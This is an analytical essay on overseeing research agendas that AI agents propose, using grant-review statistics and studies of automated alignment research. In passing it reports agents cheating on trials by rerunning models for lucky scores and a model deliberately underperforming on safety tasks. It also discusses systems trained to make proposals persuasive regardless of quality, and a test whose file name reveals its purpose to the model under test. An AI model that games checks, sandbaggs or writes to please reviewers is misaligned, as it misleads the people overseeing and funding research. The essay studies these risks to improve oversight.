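Among good NIH applications, the correlation between reviewers' shared opinion and later citations was only about 0.2. If experts' shared opinion has a correlation of 0.2 with success, a model that agrees with that opinion at 0.9 could have a correlation with success anywhere from −0.25 to 0.61. Even near-perfect agreement would therefore not show whether the model was a useful forecaster or worse than chance. If the experts' correlation with success were 0.8, the model's would be between 0.46 and 0.98, and agreement would be good evidence of skill. Nobody has measured the experts' correlation with success for AI safety proposals.

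Agreement with experts is still worth measuring for some purposes. A model that predicts what a colleague will say about a draft can save that colleague time, whether or not the colleague is right. Expert opinion is also more reliable on some points than others, and a model that misses flaws most experts notice is probably making a mistake. Some safety research, such as forecasting the risks from future AI systems, has no results anyone can check yet, so expert opinion may be the only standard available. But training a model to match that opinion would teach it the experts' mistakes, and a test that used the same opinion as its answer key would mark those mistakes as correct.

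## How could people oversee research agendas that AI systems propose?

AI agents can already find better solutions to some safety problems than experts propose, and they come up with ideas faster than scientists can test them. People still decide which directions get money and computing time. Nobody appears to have tested a complete system for overseeing AI-proposed agendas, so anyone designing one has to rely on early experiments with agents and on evidence from grant review.

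### Where agents beat experts' ideas

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten known kinds of misbehaviour in language models to fix, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, worked on each problem. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small model with it, and got a score from several public tests. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

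For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours developing their ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw its results, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem and learned from each score. Taking the highest of 150 noisy scores also overstates how good the top method is. If all 150 methods were equally good, luck alone would put the top score about 2.6 standard errors too high.

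A second comparison is more informative about choosing research directions. Thirty runs started from a researcher's idea and 30 started from whatever the agents chose. The choice of starting point made no detectable difference to how well the runs did on these problems, but people had already decided which problems mattered and how to measure them.

### More ideas than anyone can test

AI is also changing how scientists choose what to study. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT and found that those exploring research directions often asked it what to investigate.

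Testing hasn't kept up with new hypotheses. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists. Of these, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about a quarter said it had shrunk. The scientists also reported a shift towards safer questions. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that the respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

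Funders face a similar problem. NIH is handling record numbers of applications. It doesn't say how many AI helped to write, and lower success rates also give scientists a reason to apply more often. But NIH (2025) reported evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. It now accepts at most six per investigator per year and refuses applications that AI has substantially developed. The record numbers came after the cap took effect, which isn't surprising, because few investigators had been submitting more than six.

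Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) adds that good writing no longer helps funders tell strong applications from weak ones. It reports that some people want funders to rely more on track records, and that Britain's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants. Either change could favour established scientists.

### What people can check

How much trouble this causes depends on how people can evaluate the research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates work with a clear numerical target, which he calls "number go up", from work without one. Chen's ten problems are the first kind, because a test score shows whether a method worked.

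Without such a target, scientists can often still rely on experiments or mathematical proof. Carlsmith calls this "normal science" and is fairly optimistic about automating it, because scientists have a good record of judging it. He is more worried about "conceptual research", such as analysing threats from future AI systems, where people can only think and argue, and must decide before they see the answer. Philosophers and forecasters of the distant future work this way, and their disagreements tend to last.

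Grant review suggests a limit to the optimism about normal science. Scientists' good record comes mostly from judging results, and they are much worse at predicting from a proposal whether research will succeed. Choosing between experiments can therefore be hard even when each would give a clear answer. Carlsmith himself says that one use of conceptual work is to help set priorities between empirical projects.

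Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research is most dangerous where flawed human judgement is the only check. Developers could reach a convincing but badly wrong conclusion that a new model is safe, even if no AI system is trying to deceive them. Training an agent to win people's approval removes the mistakes people notice, so most of the remaining mistakes are ones people miss.

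Agents that share the same training may also make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%.

Bowkis and colleagues describe steering a body of research as one of the tasks that are hard to supervise. They expect people to act much like a funding body in the later stages of automation. A bad choice of direction is usually less dangerous than a false assurance of safety, because people can change direction later. But a bad choice becomes dangerous if the agenda leaves out the studies that would have revealed a problem.

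Early evidence suggests that AI-proposed agendas can be narrow. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods that Chen's agents proposed used the same basic technique. The agents' scores still improved, but a reviewer who reads proposals one at a time could easily miss what they all leave out. Evans (2026) reports in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* that no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, a prediction that an effect doesn't exist.

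### Picking the best of 1,000 proposals

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 proposals and reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.2 with true quality. That is the rough estimate for NIH reviewers' shared opinion and later citations among good applications. If scores and quality follow bell curves, the top score will be about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. By the selection-gain formula, the true quality of the winning proposal will average

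0.2 × 3.24 ≈ 0.65 standard deviations above the mean

This gain is worthwhile but much smaller than one would expect from the score. The winner would still have about a one-in-four chance of being worse than the average proposal. One person would need about four working weeks to read all 1,000 proposals at ten minutes each.

Now suppose the developers train the system on reviewers' scores. If it learned to make every proposal more attractive by the same amount, the ranking wouldn't change. But reviewers rely on clues. A vague account of how an experiment might fail, for example, often means that the applicant hasn't thought the idea through. A system that learned to write a convincing account for every idea, good or bad, would remove that clue. If it removed all of them, the correlation would fall to zero, and so would the gain:

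0 × 3.24 = 0

The winning proposal would be no better on average than one drawn at random, but its score would be 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so reviewers couldn't tell from the scores that anything was wrong. If more persuasive proposals tended to be slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.1 between persuasiveness and quality, the winner would be about 0.32 standard deviations worse on average than a proposal chosen by lottery.

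No study has shown a correlation falling to zero in this way, but there is evidence for parts of this account. In Evans's study, 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas. They favoured ideas resembling their own and valued probability over novelty. A fairly small model trained on those ratings predicted them up to 27% better than leading models did. A developer could use such a model to filter out poor ideas, but also to teach a system what scientists like to read.

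Grant applicants try to please reviewers too, so the 0.2 already reflects some salesmanship. But an applicant might get a few sets of comments a year, while an AI system in training can get feedback on thousands of proposals. A funder's applicants also have different backgrounds and make different mistakes, whereas a single model may have written all 1,000 proposals. For these reasons, 0.2 is probably too high for AI proposals. But people overseeing AI research have an advantage over NIH, because they can often try an idea for very little money.

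### Trying ideas out

Suppose reviewers pick the 50 highest-scoring proposals and the funder runs a small trial of each. Suppose the trial results correlate with true quality at 0.6, a figure chosen only for illustration. The table shows the average quality of the final choice, in standard deviations above the mean.

| How the funder chooses | If scores correlate with quality at 0.2 | If scores are worthless |
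| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score among 3 proposals | 0.17 | 0 |
| Best score among 1,000 proposals | 0.65 | 0 |
| Best trial result among the 50 top-scored | 1.72 | 1.35 |

If the reviewers' scores become worthless, a funder that uses trials loses only about a fifth of the gain. Trials are therefore probably the best protection against persuasive proposals wherever they are cheap and informative. For example, Google DeepMind reports that its Co-Scientist system proposed three existing drugs for liver scarring, while Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher, picked two others. In tests on human liver cells, two of the system's three drugs worked and neither of Peltz's did. Five drugs are too few to show who chooses better in general, and a company is likely to publicise its successes, but the tests showed which of these drugs worked in the cells, and more discussion couldn't have.

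A small trial can mislead if the idea doesn't work at full scale. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* describes an earlier project in which agents looked for ways to train a strong model under weak supervision. The agents' most effective method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic used its production systems to try it on Claude Sonnet 4. The methods in Chen's study did work on models up to 4.7 times larger, but the original models were very small.

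A trial's result depends on both the idea and whoever runs the trial. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), AI models turned research ideas into working experiments. On one task, Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 84% of its own ideas to run, but GPT-5 got only 42% of those same ideas to run. A funder that used GPT-5 and counted every failed run against the idea would have rejected many ideas that another model could at least have tested. A model might also do badly on purpose. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that it caught GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks.

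Agents can also cheat on trials. Chen's team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had rerun the same model hoping for a luckier score. Keeping one test hidden from the agents helped to expose lucky or narrow gains, but a hidden test can't reveal harm that nobody measures well. The agents' best methods lowered scores on an instruction-following test in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the check for side effects because each drop was within the margin of error, although drops in all ten cases are unlikely to be due to chance.

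A trial of slow research may take almost as long as the project itself. Cells need time to grow, and some failures in AI systems may appear only after days of work. Chen and colleagues worry that this will make progress on alignment slower than progress on capabilities, where feedback comes more easily. Conceptual research may have no experiment to run.

### Deciding when to stop

Funders can also pay for research in stages and stop what isn't working, as ARPA-E does. Chen's agents followed a simple version of this rule and stopped after 48 hours or when their scores levelled off. Setting a stopping rule beforehand makes it harder for anyone, human or AI, to keep a favourite project going by reinterpreting poor results.

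How well staging awards works depends on whether good projects look promising early. In the earlier example of a funder with $20 million, staging doubled the expected number of successes from one to two, because the first stage stopped two thirds of the bad projects and none of the good ones. If instead only 40% of the good projects and 30% of the bad ones looked promising after the first stage, the funder could try about 25 ideas rather than ten, but it would stop most of the good ones and end up with about one success, the same as without stages.

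Slow research is likely to resemble that second case. A stopping rule might also push the agenda towards quick results, since an AI system rewarded when its projects pass each stage would learn to propose projects with early milestones. Funders could reduce this by setting different deadlines for different kinds of work, but someone would then have to judge which slow projects deserve more time, which is the kind of forecast the stages were meant to replace.

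### Discussion and confidence

Reviewers can discuss their disagreements and then count only the judgements they feel sure about. In Baig and colleagues' study of safety proposals, doing both raised agreement between researchers. Some of the original disagreements arose because one person had misread the proposal, which a short conversation can fix.

But agreement doesn't show that the researchers were right, and in DellaVigna and Vivalt's social science forecasts, the more confident forecasters were less accurate. Filtering also discards most of the judgements, so a funder would still need another way to decide about most proposals. A system trained on the remaining judgements would learn what makes reviewers confident.

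Discussion is probably most useful for finding flaws. It has less to offer when reviewers must choose between several sound directions.

### Funding some low-ranked proposals

A funder could learn what its reviewers wrongly reject by supporting some safe proposals picked at random from the whole ranking, a test that Lindner and Nakamura described. No funder seems to have published such a test, so the case for it is an inference from the statistics and older studies, such as the one of wartime pilots.

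AI research could make the test far cheaper. About 200 randomly chosen projects would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. At $1.7 million each, like the NIH grants that Jacob and Lefgren studied, they would cost $340 million. Two hundred trials like the ones Chen's agents ran would take about 100 hours of training time on one chip.

The funder would have to repeat the test as the AI systems changed, because reviewers whose scores predicted one model's results might misjudge the next model's proposals. A random sample would also show whether the scores had stopped predicting results, which is the danger in the example of 1,000 proposals. But it would reveal little about rare breakthroughs, since a sample of 200 might contain none.

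The results are also only as reliable as the measure of success. If the small trials don't predict what works at full scale, the funder will learn only which reviewers can predict the results of small trials. The funder could check this by running a few randomly chosen projects at full scale, though that would bring back much of the cost.

### Keeping a record of predictions

Reviewers could record how likely they think each project is to meet a stated target, and so could the AI systems that propose the projects. A standard way to score such forecasts is

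penalty = (forecast − result)²

where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Someone who gives a project a 90% chance gets a penalty of 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time. With enough forecasts, a funder can see whose judgement deserves more weight, as Franzoni and colleagues could in Denmark because each score was linked to a reviewer.

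Chen's agents already had to keep part of such a record. Before seeing any results, each agent wrote a short paper describing its method and the reasons for it, and nobody could alter the paper afterwards. A separate AI monitor rejected the method if the code differed materially from the description. These rules prevent an agent from inventing a rationale once it has seen the results, but the papers contained no forecasts, so they don't show whether the agents could predict which methods would work.

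A track record is less useful for judging an AI system than for judging a scientist. If a project takes five years, newer models will have replaced the one that proposed it long before the result arrives. Testing a model on existing findings is faster. Carlsmith suggests taking findings that a model hasn't seen, such as recent results in string theory, and checking whether physicists from other specialties can use the model to reach them. If they can, the same way of working with the model might be trustworthy on questions nobody has answered yet. This test is more limited for research agendas, because we only know the results of directions that somebody tried.

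The problem is hardest for conceptual research, where there may never be a result to check a forecast against. Researchers could instead plant subtle errors in arguments and see whether reviewers find them, with or without help from AI, as Carlsmith proposes for philosophy. This would measure a useful skill, but only for errors that somebody thought to plant, and AI systems may make mistakes that people wouldn't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that tests whether a model is secretly scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", from which the model could infer the test's purpose.
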